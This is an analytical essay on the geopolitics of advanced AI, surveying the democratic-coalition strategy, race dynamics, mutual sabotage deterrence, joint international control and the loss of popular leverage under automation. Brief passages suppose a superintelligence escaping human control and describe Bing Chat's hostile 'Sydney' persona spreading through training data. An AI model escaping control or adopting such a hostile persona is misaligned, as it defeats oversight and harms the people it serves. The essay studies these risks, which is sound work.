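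In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed that a coalition of democracies should lead in AI. Under this "entente" strategy, the democracies would secure the supply of AI chips, keep chips from adversaries, and use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". They would also offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported them. Amodei hoped that this might lead to an "eternal 1991", an allusion to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. The physicist Max Tegmark, who reports that other people privately call the strategy "hegemony" or "crush China", considers it fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests in *The AGI Entente Delusion*.

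Amodei returned to the subject in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he imagines powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He fears autocrats would use it to carry out orders that most people would find too inhumane to obey. An intelligence explosion might also make the leading country very hard to catch, so he thinks it essential that no authoritarian country develops powerful AI first.

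He also sees problems with a balance of power. Several autocracies with comparable AI might divide up the world, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. None could conquer the others, but each could repress its own people, as in Two Palaces. A coalition of democracies would be free at home, and he thinks it could also contain autocracies and limit their abuses if its lead were large enough.

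Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* later explained how the coalition would work. Members would share chips and chip-making equipment freely with each other and deny them to adversaries. They would coordinate their safety rules, spread the economic benefits of AI and defend each other with AI-powered drones and cyberdefences. They would also have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it. Each country would keep full authority over its own affairs. The coalition would begin with like-minded democracies and then admit other countries willing to meet its standards, making it "more and more attractive" to join. Ideally, the whole world would eventually become part of it.

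This proposal is closer to Bostrom's singleton than it looks. If AI keeps getting easier to build, a coalition can't prevent many others from acquiring dangerous systems just by staying ahead. It would have to either persuade them to join or stop them. Chip controls might stop them for a while, but Amodei thinks these controls can delay autocracies by only a few years, because autocracies will eventually make their own chips.

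### The danger from the leaders themselves

Amodei counts democracies among the actors he fears might misuse AI to seize or hold power. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party first, because it combines strong AI with an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. Democracies with advanced AI come second, ahead of undemocratic countries that merely host large data centres. AI companies come next, which he admits is awkward for the head of one to say. They lack a state's legitimacy, but they have the best models and the most expertise, and could use their products to manipulate millions of customers.

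Amodei worries that, because AI tools need so few operators, a democratic government might use them to get round the laws and customs that stop armies and intelligence agencies from turning on the public. He compares armed democracies to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it. He would let democracies use AI for national defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries", which rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. He finds autonomous weapons harder to judge, because democracies may need them, and his main fear is that too few people will have their "fingers on the button".

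In the later essay, Amodei suggests letting judges or a legal review panel switch such weapons off, and banning their domestic use. He would also give anyone facing legal or regulatory action access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses against them. He recommends that companies have more separation of powers than is usual in business. Anthropic has an independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, to hold the company to its mission.

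The Decoder, a news site about AI, reports that some critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fears to limit competition. Others point to its $200 million contract with the Pentagon and its partnership with Palantir, a data-analysis company that helps the US immigration authorities track migrants. These criticisms don't refute Amodei's argument, but the strategy does call for closer ties between AI companies and democratic governments, the two kinds of organisation he fears most after autocracies. Its safety therefore depends heavily on limits that neither has much incentive to adopt, and Amodei says that American policymakers have largely rejected even his modest proposals for regulation and export controls.

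### A world without outsiders

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks that unifying the world would remove one of the main protections against tyranny. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), he argues that the existence of other countries helped end the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century. Nazi Germany lost a war. In the Soviet Union and China, the first generation of rulers died, and their less committed successors could see that freer countries were doing much better. A totalitarian world government would have no foreign enemies to defeat it and no richer neighbours to make its officials doubt the system, and its subjects would have nowhere to flee. Caplan puts the chance at 5 per cent that such a government will arise within the next thousand years and then last for at least another thousand. He warns that people who set up a world government to avoid some other catastrophe might bring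 this one about.

This is a serious objection to the vulnerable world argument, which supports creating a global authority to guard against a danger that may not exist. A defender of the singleton can reply that a world government could have a constitution, courts and elections. But constitutions sometimes fail. When one does today, other countries remain outside that government's control, and under a world government there would be none.

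A defender of the democratic coalition can say that it would not be a world government. Its members would keep their own laws and armies, and those that make chips or chip-making equipment would have some leverage over a leading member that became tyrannical. This is a better answer, at least while countries can leave without serious harm to themselves. But Amodei's plan is to make life outside the coalition steadily less attractive, and its members may come to depend on one country's AI for their defence. If all of them did, their formal sovereignty would give them little real independence.

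The leaders can also question whether other states would still do much to limit oppression. Envy of a freer neighbour weakened the Soviet Union because officials and citizens could act on it. That envy would be less of a threat to a ruler whose police and soldiers were machines, and a foreign army could hardly remove a ruler with nuclear weapons and advanced AI. If so, refusing to let anyone lead would not preserve the protection other states once provided, since AI would already have weakened it. Some protection may remain, however. Even a ruler who has nothing to fear from his subjects may behave better if other states can punish him, and free countries can at least take in refugees and preserve the knowledge that people can live differently.

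### Does the race defeat itself?

Caplan's objection is about what would happen after somebody won the race. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that states should not try to win it. For the sake of argument, they accept the premises of those who want a race, namely that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states know this, act rationally and care above all about survival. They then try to show that even then, racing would be a serious mistake.

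If the Chinese government believes that an American superintelligence would destroy its second-strike capability, it has a reason to attack American data centres and chip factories before the project succeeds. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons, hoping to keep the war limited. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States could avoid such an attack. Its rivals might fail to see the importance of superintelligence, but then they would not be racing, and the United States would not need to race them. The United States might hide the project, but huge data centres are hard to conceal, and spies penetrated even the Manhattan Project. Or its rivals might hold back because they expected to win, but that requires a very close race, in which nobody has time to spare for safety.

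Aschenbrenner and Amodei both want a lead long enough that some of it can be used to work on safety. The paper's most damaging argument is that a lead that long might convince a rival that it could not catch up and had better use force. Spying does not solve this problem, because the lead disappears if rivals can steal the technology, and if they cannot, they have one less alternative to attacking.

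The other two dangers also follow from the assumption that superintelligence would be decisive. To be decisive, it would have to surpass both existing armies and every other AI system, which probably means it would have improved extremely fast. Developers would then have very little time to learn to control it, and a system that could defeat any army would be catastrophic if it escaped. If they did control it, the few people who gave it orders would have as great an advantage over the rest of their own country as over its enemies, creating the danger of a coup that Forethought describes.

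So why would anyone race? The usual answer is that states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman think that they are in a trust dilemma instead, in which each state would rather hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same. They illustrate it with made-up payoffs. For each state, these are:

| | If the other state holds back | If the other state races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
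| Race | 2 | 1 |

A state that expects its rival to hold back does better by holding back too, because that is worth 10 and racing is worth only 2. If it expects the rival to race, it does better by racing. If the probability that the rival holds back is *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 1 + *p*. On these numbers, holding back is better whenever *p* is greater than one in nine. An inspection system could therefore be far from perfect and still give a state enough confidence to hold back. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

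The result depends almost entirely on the payoff of 2 for racing while the other side holds back. If it were 9, a state would do better to hold back only if it thought its rival more likely than not to do the same. If it were 12, racing would be better whatever the rival did, and the states would be back in a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman keep the number low because even a lone racer might provoke an attack, lose control of its AI or lose its freedom at home. But a lone racer would have less reason to hurry, so it might be less likely to lose control. Anyone who expects victory to give democracies a lasting version of the advantage they held in 1991 will also put the number much higher.

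Amodei thinks that if democratic countries stopped building advanced AI, authoritarian ones would carry on, because AI is so valuable and nobody has a meaningful way to enforce an agreement. Katzke and Futerman themselves show how a state might reason like this. Suppose the United States thinks that a superintelligence it built would have a 10 per cent chance of escaping human control. It also thinks that if it doesn't build one, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will, which it considers equally bad. It will then build one, even at some risk to everyone's survival. An agreement could change this decision by bringing the chance that China builds one below 10 per cent. Whether inspections could achieve that is a factual question, which neither side can settle by reasoning about the incentives to race.

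The leaders' best reply is probably that Katzke and Futerman's argument works only against people who are sure that superintelligence would be decisive. A government might think there is only a one in five chance of this, which could be enough to justify trying to stay ahead but too little to make a rival risk nuclear war. This reply is reasonable, but it becomes weaker as AI improves. If an intelligence explosion visibly began in one country, the others would become much more confident that the result would be decisive, just when they had the least opportunity to negotiate.

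### Losing, fighting and losing control

Rendall and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by considering the risks of defeat, war and loss of control, without assuming that a lead in AI would be decisive.

Those who favour a race answer the worry about losing by arguing that a country which does not compete will certainly lose to one that does. This would be convincing if China were already racing, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that it is. China does not obviously talk or behave in public as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first, and there is not yet the kind of secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks that people connected with the United States created and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing for lasting dominance. The American government has not always acted as if it believed the story, since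 it has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

The leaders can fairly argue that a government's intentions can change faster than countries can build factories. China has the second-strongest AI in the world, whatever its government plans to do with it, and a democracy that waited for proof of a race might act too late. But if China is not racing, cutting off its chips and announcing that democracies will outclass it militarily could well provoke it to start.

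As for war, Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner seems to assume that China would let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking, and that Washington could then intimidate Beijing, or disarm it and overthrow its government with acceptable losses. They do not think a deliberate attack is certain, or even easy to imagine at present, because political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and going to war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless research would be very strange.

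But a race could also make accidental war more likely. It would encourage armies to automate, leaving less time to think in a crisis. A state falling behind might be tempted to let machines decide when to launch its nuclear weapons, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating such decisions. States can't count AI capabilities the way they can count missiles, so two states might each go to war expecting to win.

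Amodei could answer that his coalition's rivals have a better option than defeat, because they can join it and share in the benefits if they accept its standards. This might be a good offer for many countries, but the Chinese Communist Party would have to give up methods it uses to stay in power. Amodei also wants to help democracies use their intelligence services "to disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". Chinese leaders who read this are unlikely to feel reassured, and they might see the coalition as an existential threat even if its offer to share AI's benefits is sincere.

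The leaders respond to the risk of losing control of AI by arguing that a lead gives them more time. Amodei would deny chips to autocracies for a few years so that democracies could use the delay to build AI more carefully. He thinks that China is several years behind in making the best chips in large numbers, and that the critical period will probably fall within those years. Laws shared by the democracies could then restrain the race between their companies. If everyone else is going to build superintelligence anyway, this is better than a close race, and people who think an international ban is unrealistic have good reason to prefer it.

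A country with a lead in AI will not necessarily use it to improve safety, though. Rendall and colleagues point out that Aschenbrenner expected the United States to care about a safety regime, whereas the Trump administration has said it wants global dominance in AI and has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would have the right goals. Companies within the leading country would also still be competing with each other. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, fear that officials who regard defeat as intolerable might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI, much as some people in the Cold War thought it better to be dead than Red.

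Rendall and colleagues recommend that countries share what they learn about keeping AI under control, since no state gains if a rival's superintelligence escapes. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A leading democracy could share methods for controlling AI in the same way without giving up its lead. It might hesitate if it feared, as Amodei does, what autocrats would do with AI. A method for making AI reliably obey the Chinese government would also make the AI more useful for ruling people who have no say in how they are governed, whereas permissive action links do not help a government oppress its population.

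## The case for balance or joint control among rival states

A government may doubt that it can safely win a race for superintelligence but also not trust its rivals to stay out of one. It could then threaten to wreck any project that would put a rival far ahead, or agree with its rivals to control the most powerful systems together. Neither option makes one state the ruler of the world or lets everyone build whatever they like.

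### Mutual sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues call the first option Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which each of two nuclear powers could destroy the other even after suffering an attack. A state has a reason to stop a rival's superintelligence project whether the rival would keep control of the system or lose it. It might begin with covert operations that spoil training runs and could go as far as missile strikes on data centres. A government that expects this response doesn't try to race ahead, because it has little to gain. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in roughly this position, because large AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage.

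MAIM would still allow a great deal of AI development, since its purpose is to stop bids for dominance. One defender of the proposal gives a fleet of thousands of AI systems that do all the work of AI research as an example of such a bid. In the defender's view, the gap between states' AI capabilities matters, rather than how capable any one state's AI is, and an intelligence explosion could quickly widen that gap. Stealing a rival's model would also count as a kind of sabotage, because it narrows the gap.

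The threat can keep the peace only if states can see what their rivals are building and roughly agree on what would provoke an attack. Sabotage must also work without starting a nuclear war, and each government must know that the others believe all this. To try to create these conditions, Hendrycks and colleagues propose making the steps of escalation clear in advance, building data centres away from cities and giving rivals some view of what happens inside them. The defender adds that states might agree to keep their computing power in a few places and leave it unprotected, so that it stays easy to disable.

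### Would the threats deter anyone?

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argue that AI lacks most of the features that make nuclear deterrence effective. A missile launch is unmistakable, and the victim knows who fired and can be almost certain of hitting back. AI, by contrast, improves in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. A state might also hide a project underground or spread it across many sites, so that the work could move elsewhere if a rival wrecked one data centre. The saboteur would also risk retaliation, and in 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

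These doubts multiply each other. Suppose Chinese leaders think there is a 50 per cent chance that an American project would allow the United States to dominate them, and a 50 per cent chance that sabotage would stop the project. Sabotage would reduce the chance of domination from 50 to 25 per cent. If they think nuclear war would be three times as bad as domination, sabotage is worth it only if its chance of causing nuclear war is below about 8 per cent. They might accept that risk for a quiet cyberattack, but probably not for a missile strike on American soil. I have invented these numbers, but in general the forms of sabotage that a state could credibly threaten are the ones least likely to stop a determined rival.

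*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) was among the first critiques of MAIM, and Mazarr restates its objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. The threat of attack may also encourage a state to hurry, because if it reached superintelligence before the attack came, it could prevent it. And because nobody could tell when the critical moment had arrived, each side would watch the other with near-paranoia, in "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

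Their commentary also compares sabotage to an exchange of chess pieces, as Mueller recalls in a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. A state that is losing the race may be glad to trade its rook for its opponent's queen. This partly supports MAIM, because it makes the weaker state's threat more credible. But it also means that the leader could not deter sabotage just by threatening to retaliate in kind, and would have to threaten something worse.

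Much depends on how well states can observe each other. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that such observation is harder than the proposal's advocates admit. The political scientist Sarah Kreps, writing in the same collection as Mueller, thinks the main danger is a long period of uncertainty about who has which capabilities, and that a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies there that haste is the danger, because it leads companies and countries to neglect safety. If Kreps is even partly right, a doctrine of attacking on ambiguous evidence is likely to make that period of uncertainty worse.

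In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answer several critics by arguing that no superpower would remain passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into a permanent advantage. They think states would probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommended it, and that the right measures could turn this impulse into stable deterrence. This is a good argument for agreeing on red lines and keeping channels of communication open, which would be useful even if MAIM were a mistake, but a weaker one for MAIM itself. As Wildeford and Delaney observe, governments now regard training AI as normal and firing missiles at data centres as outrageous. MAIM would require them to see some training runs as acts of war. They would have to give up a taboo against such attacks, which helps to keep the peace, for a deterrent that may not work.

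Mazarr's deepest objection is that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. The nuclear powers avoided war because neither could gain by striking first, whereas peace under MAIM depends on each side being able to strike first and succeed. A state that secretly protected one large data centre would escape the threat of such a strike, and rivals who suspected this would have a reason to attack early.

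Even if MAIM worked perfectly, it would protect people only from foreign domination, and would do nothing for the subjects in Two Palaces.

### Riding out the transition

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry resilient enough to survive attacks and develop ways to counter the new weapons that AI may give its adversaries, rather than try to win the AI race or slow it. They take inspiration from the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry in the Cold War. A state that can survive an attack has less need to strike first, and its enemies have less to gain from attacking it.

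Mazarr's own alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, is similar. He would add formal promises not to attack the other side's AI projects, better intelligence about them, and enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind.

MAIM leaves data centres exposed so that rivals can feel safe, whereas strategies such as Rideout protect them. Mueller acknowledges that a state can't maximise both its protection and the reassurance that its vulnerability gives rivals, but he thinks most resilience measures pose little or no threat to others. That seems right for spare data centres and better cybersecurity, so long as AI is one source of power among many. But if superintelligence were decisive, a data centre that nobody could disable would seriously threaten other states.

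Mazarr avoids this problem by denying that superintelligence will arrive suddenly. He expects it to come in many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others, with years of testing and manufacturing between a discovery and its use. If he is right, resilience is clearly the better policy, because no single advance would justify a war. Otherwise, a resilient leader could pull ahead, and its rivals could stop it only with a very large attack.

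### Why the Baruch Plan failed

Joint control would remove the need for such threats, and governments once tried to arrange it for atomic energy. In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its representative Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activity, starting with uranium mining, and inspect the rest. No permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a state that broke the rules. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

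The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with states banning atomic weapons and destroying the existing ones before they settled the controls. Each side was asking the other to take the first risk. The American plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory to inspectors and stop work on its own bomb while the Americans still had theirs, whereas the Soviet plan required the Americans to disarm and then trust a closed dictatorship. Soviet leaders also expected the United States to command a majority in any body without a veto. In December 1946, ten of the twelve members of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could not go ahead without Soviet agreement, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

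A better offer might still have failed, since Stalin was already determined to have a bomb. But the quarrel over who should go first is relevant to AI. The prospects for agreement are better in one respect, because the United States and China are much closer to parity in AI than the United States and the Soviet Union were in nuclear weapons in 1946, and neither would have to give up a monopoly.

Some proposals for AI are about as far-reaching as Baruch's. In *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis propose giving a single institution the exclusive right to develop advanced AI. Its members would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. *AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence* combines deterrence with joint control, extending MAIM and building on earlier plans for centralised international control.

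### Arms control and the AI cartel

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, think that ordinary arms control cannot work for AI. Inspectors can visit a nuclear power plant without learning much about a country's tanks or submarines, because nuclear technology has a narrow range of uses. AI is used throughout the economy and the military, and the same system might plan deliveries or direct a swarm of drones. To find out which it was doing, inspectors might need to examine its algorithms, its training data and how its owners use it, which would expose the country's military weaknesses and its companies' secrets. Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for this situation, in which inspections thorough enough to catch cheating would reveal more than any state could accept.

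This argument is strongest against attempts to ban military uses of AI. It has less force against a limit on the size of training runs. Inspectors could check such a limit by counting chips and measuring a data centre's electricity use, without reading anyone's algorithms, and they would not need to distinguish civilian from military AI if the limit covered both. But the limit would be cruder than a ban on military uses, and hidden or widely scattered computing power could defeat it.

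Vaynman and Volpe instead propose that the leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to keep military systems distinguishable from civilian ones. Governments have done this before with rockets. In the 1960s, American and Soviet long-range missiles and space rockets stood on similar launch sites. By the 1970s, the missiles were in hardened underground silos while the space rockets remained above ground, so observers could tell them apart. The cartel could require military AI to carry a cryptographic mark, run on special chips, stay off civilian networks and explain its decisions in terms people can follow. Members would audit each other and sell military AI only to states that accepted the same standards.

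Companies might have good reasons to join. Governments are large customers and can insist on certified products. Firms also fear exclusion. The American chemical industry stood to lose perhaps $600 million a year if it stayed outside the Chemical Weapons Convention. States can also provide enforcement that companies can't, such as customs checks.

However, a mark on military AI mainly identifies honest users, because a state that wanted to cheat could use unmarked civilian systems in its army. The cartel would need some way to detect this. Vaynman and Volpe accept that cheating would be too tempting if it gave a state a large or lasting advantage, or if the first state to reach AGI could eliminate its adversaries. Their plan therefore assumes that any lead would be short. The cartel would also do little for people whose own governments oppress them, since police and censors can use civilian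 AI and the cartel's members would have no obvious reason to stop them.

### Who would restrain a joint body?

A consortium with a monopoly on advanced AI would be close to Bostrom's singleton, with a committee in charge. If one member captured the committee, that member would control the world's only advanced AI. Giving every member a veto would make capture harder, but the consortium might then be unable to punish anyone, which Baruch wanted to avoid.

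The American report on which Baruch's plan drew, written under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, suggested a partial solution. The authority would distribute its plants among many countries. If a government seized the plants on its territory, other countries would notice and would still have plants on theirs. A joint AI project could likewise divide its data centres among its members and require several of them to approve any large use of the system. Each member might also keep the ability to shut down the data centres on its territory.

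Joint control is less secure for AI than it would have been for uranium. People would notice if someone seized a factory, but a spy could copy a model's weights and leave the original in place. Engineers from one member state might also secretly train the system to serve them. Members would therefore need to inspect the system as well as the buildings.

Mutual vetoes also would not protect people from measures that all the member governments supported. Such agreement is possible because rulers who distrust each other may still share an interest in staying in power. There might also be no outsiders left to help their subjects, as Caplan fears of a world government. A consortium of democracies would be safer in this respect, but without China it would not end the rivalry.

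### When restraint is stable

Game theory can clarify when states would choose restraint in the first place. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, published by the research organisation RAND, imagine two identical states. Each chooses, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that neglects safety. Exactly one of them will develop AGI first. The model has four quantities:

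- *A* is the payoff for the state that gets AGI first.
- *B* is the payoff for the other state, which can still adopt the technology later.
- *x* is the chance that a state which keeps to the baseline pace comes first anyway when its rival accelerates. It is less than one half. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance.
- *c* is a cost that both states bear if either accelerates. It covers misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

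If both states hold back, each can expect (*A* + *B*)/2. A state that accelerates alone can expect (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c*. Subtracting the first from the second shows that it gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. So restraint is stable when

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) < *c*.

Suppose that *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.2. The gain from accelerating alone is then 0.3 × 80, or 24. Each state's expected payoffs depend on *c* as follows:

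| | If *c* is 10 | If *c* is 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 74 | 54 |
| It holds back alone | 26 | 6 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |

The states are in a prisoner's dilemma when the cost is 10 and in a trust dilemma like Katzke and Futerman's when it is 30. In the trust dilemma, restraint and racing are both stable.

On these figures, a state should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than 80 per cent likely to do the same. On Katzke and Futerman's figures, the threshold is about 11 per cent. The thresholds differ mainly because Abraham and colleagues assume that a state joining a race already under way does not increase the danger. They recognise that this may be false. If two racing states are more dangerous than one, the threshold would be lower than 80 per cent.

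The model also shows why sharing might work. If the cost stays at 10 but the winner would share so much that coming second was worth 70, the gain from accelerating alone falls to 0.3 × 30, or 9. That is less than the cost, so restraint becomes stable. A joint project would make *A* and *B* equal, so there would be no advantage in coming first. Without such a project, a promise to share is subject to the commitment problem.

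In a second version, the states choose again in each round until AGI arrives. If one accelerates, the other can punish it by accelerating in every later round. This threat can keep both from accelerating if AGI is probably many rounds away and if, until then, both earn more when they hold back than when they race. The second condition is doubtful, since faster progress may bring in more money. As AGI gets closer, fewer rounds remain in which to punish a state that accelerates, so an agreement may be hardest to keep shortly before AGI arrives, when it matters most.

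*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND publication, models sabotage and reaches a gloomier result. The United States and China would achieve the most economic growth by cooperating, but in equilibrium they sabotage each other. MAIM's supporters hope instead that the threat of sabotage alone will be enough. The possibility of AI-designed "wonder weapons" makes the outcome worse, as do pre-emptive strikes and repeating the game, whereas in the model of Abraham and colleagues repetition can help.

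Root finds that cooperation becomes possible once the model includes growing risks that both states share, such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation. Abraham and colleagues' result likewise requires *c* to be large. If developers learned to make AI reliably obedient, one of the main shared dangers would shrink, which would lower *c*. Each state would then have less reason to hold back, although the dangers of war and tyranny would remain.

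### The US–China dialogue and the calls to slow down

In June 2026, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) saw "little sign" of an AI arms control agreement between the United States and China. There was some movement in September, when Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate the pace of progress, and for global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed and promised to match that commitment, according to the newspaper Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026).

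Later that month, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Chinese statement used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" instead, according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The next exchange is due by November.

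A channel for communicating about incidents could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, which would be valuable under both MAIM and Rideout. But it does not verify anything, so it does not give either state the confidence in the other's restraint that the models require. The Associated Press also reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026) that Trump said the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes", which gives the Chinese government little reason to slow down first if it believes him.

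## The case that people lose leverage whoever controls AI

A lasting agreement between the United States and China could prevent a war over AI and still leave ordinary people in both countries with nothing their rulers need. If AI did the work, brought in the revenue and staffed the army, states and companies could neglect most people without losing much, whether AI had one controller or many.

### The intelligence curse

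*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that states and companies look after people mainly out of self-interest, because people generate taxes and profits and can remove rulers by voting or rebelling. Drago and Laine expect AI that can replace most workers to gradually weaken these motives. Companies would replace workers with AI because it was cheaper and better, and any company that refused would lose to its competitors. They would stop hiring junior staff, then lay off senior staff, and a few might replace their chief executives. Money that once paid wages would go to the owners of AI and of the chips, land and energy it needs. Governments would therefore collect less tax from workers and more from AI companies. Good schools and a safety net would no longer pay for themselves, and a government that kept funding them might fall behind rivals that spent the money on AI. Eventually,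 most people would have little bargaining power and would depend on charity, which they might not receive.

Drago and Laine argue that people could lose leverage even if nobody seizes power or wants to hurt anyone. Their argument doesn't require a single winner, since they expect several states and companies to have comparable AI. They name the intelligence curse after the resource curse, the tendency of states that depend on oil or mineral revenue to neglect their people. They think AI would be worse than oil, because an oil state still needs some workers and its rulers know that the oil can run out.

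Some people reply that we will always want humans to do some jobs, such as teaching. Drago and Laine agree that parents may prefer human teachers, but think that nobody powerful would have a reason to fund the schools. This may be true of a government that cares only about revenue. But parents with money of their own could still pay the teachers, so it matters a great deal whether people have income that does not come from work.

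### What people can withhold

The following case shows how a change in the tax base could affect people's leverage. All its figures are illustrative.

In *Two Budgets*, a state collects 70 per cent of its revenue from taxes on wages, 10 per cent from five AI companies of equal size, and 20 per cent from other sources. All its soldiers and police are human. Twenty years later, it collects 10 per cent from wages and 70 per cent from the five AI companies, and machines do nine-tenths of the work of its army and police.

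Each group can withhold something from the state:

| | First budget | Second budget |
|---|---|---|
| Half of all workers strike | 35% of revenue | 5% of revenue |
| Half of all soldiers and police refuse orders | 50% of the state's force | 5% of the state's force |
| One AI company moves abroad | 2% of revenue | 14% of revenue |
| Voters reject the government | Its legal right to govern | Its legal right to govern |

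Under the second budget, the state would lose more revenue if one AI company left than if half the workforce went on strike. With fifty AI companies instead of five, each could withhold only 1.4 per cent of the revenue, but the workers would have no more leverage.

The state also has less reason to invest in its workers. Suppose it spends 40 per cent of its revenue on their health and education, and would lose all its wage taxes if it stopped. Stopping would leave it worse off by 30 per cent of its revenue under the first budget, but better off by the same amount under the second.

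The table simplifies leverage. A general strike would also reduce sales and profits, so the table understates what workers can withhold under the first budget. An AI company cannot easily move its data centres abroad, and the state might seize them if the company tried to leave. But the direction of the change seems right if AI replaces most workers.

Rich countries do not yet get most of their revenue from companies. According to Drago and Laine, corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of the average revenue of countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich states, in 2022. Oil provides about 30 per cent of state revenue in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine suggest that the intelligence curse is taking hold when other countries' budgets start to resemble those of Norway and Saudi Arabia. This is a useful warning sign, but it does not show that a state neglects its people,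 since Norway looks after its citizens very well.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well both because people influence them deliberately, for instance by voting or boycotting a company, and because these systems cannot run without human work and thought. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has been true of every society so far.

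People provide most of the economy's supply and demand. Labour receives about 60 per cent of American national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. If wages collapsed, people would lose their influence both as workers and as customers. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative disempowerment, in which people may grow richer while their share of economic decisions shrinks, and absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

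Culture has so far depended on people too. Ideas needed human followers to spread, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to die out. AI could remove this limit by producing and spreading ideas itself. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat developed a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, and the posts ended up in the data that companies used to train later models. Even models from other companies will now behave like Sydney after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that Sydney did little harm. The example shows that a pattern can spread because machines reproduce it easily, but it doesn't show that such patterns will be bad for people.

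Finally, states need people as taxpayers, soldiers, police and officials. Drago and Laine also discuss this, but Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to the law. Human officials and judges use discretion when they apply laws, and people can usually find out roughly what the laws mean. If AI drafted and interpreted legislation, the laws might become so complex that nobody could use the legal system without AI.

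Kulveit and colleagues doubt that a healthy state would correct an unhealthy economy, or the reverse, because each can also spread harm to the other. Companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to lobby governments and shape public opinion. A state that gives people an income to lift them out of poverty gains a new power over them, since it can threaten to stop paying.

The two works disagree about who would gain the power that most people lost. Drago and Laine expect it to go to the people who own or govern AI, at least for a while. Kulveit and colleagues think these people could lose control too, even if every AI system did what its user asked. An obedient AI might draft laws that a minister could not understand, and she might sign them because another obedient AI told her they were sound. Companies might each tell their AI to increase profits, and states might each tell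 theirs to outcompete other states, and together they might produce results that none of them wanted.

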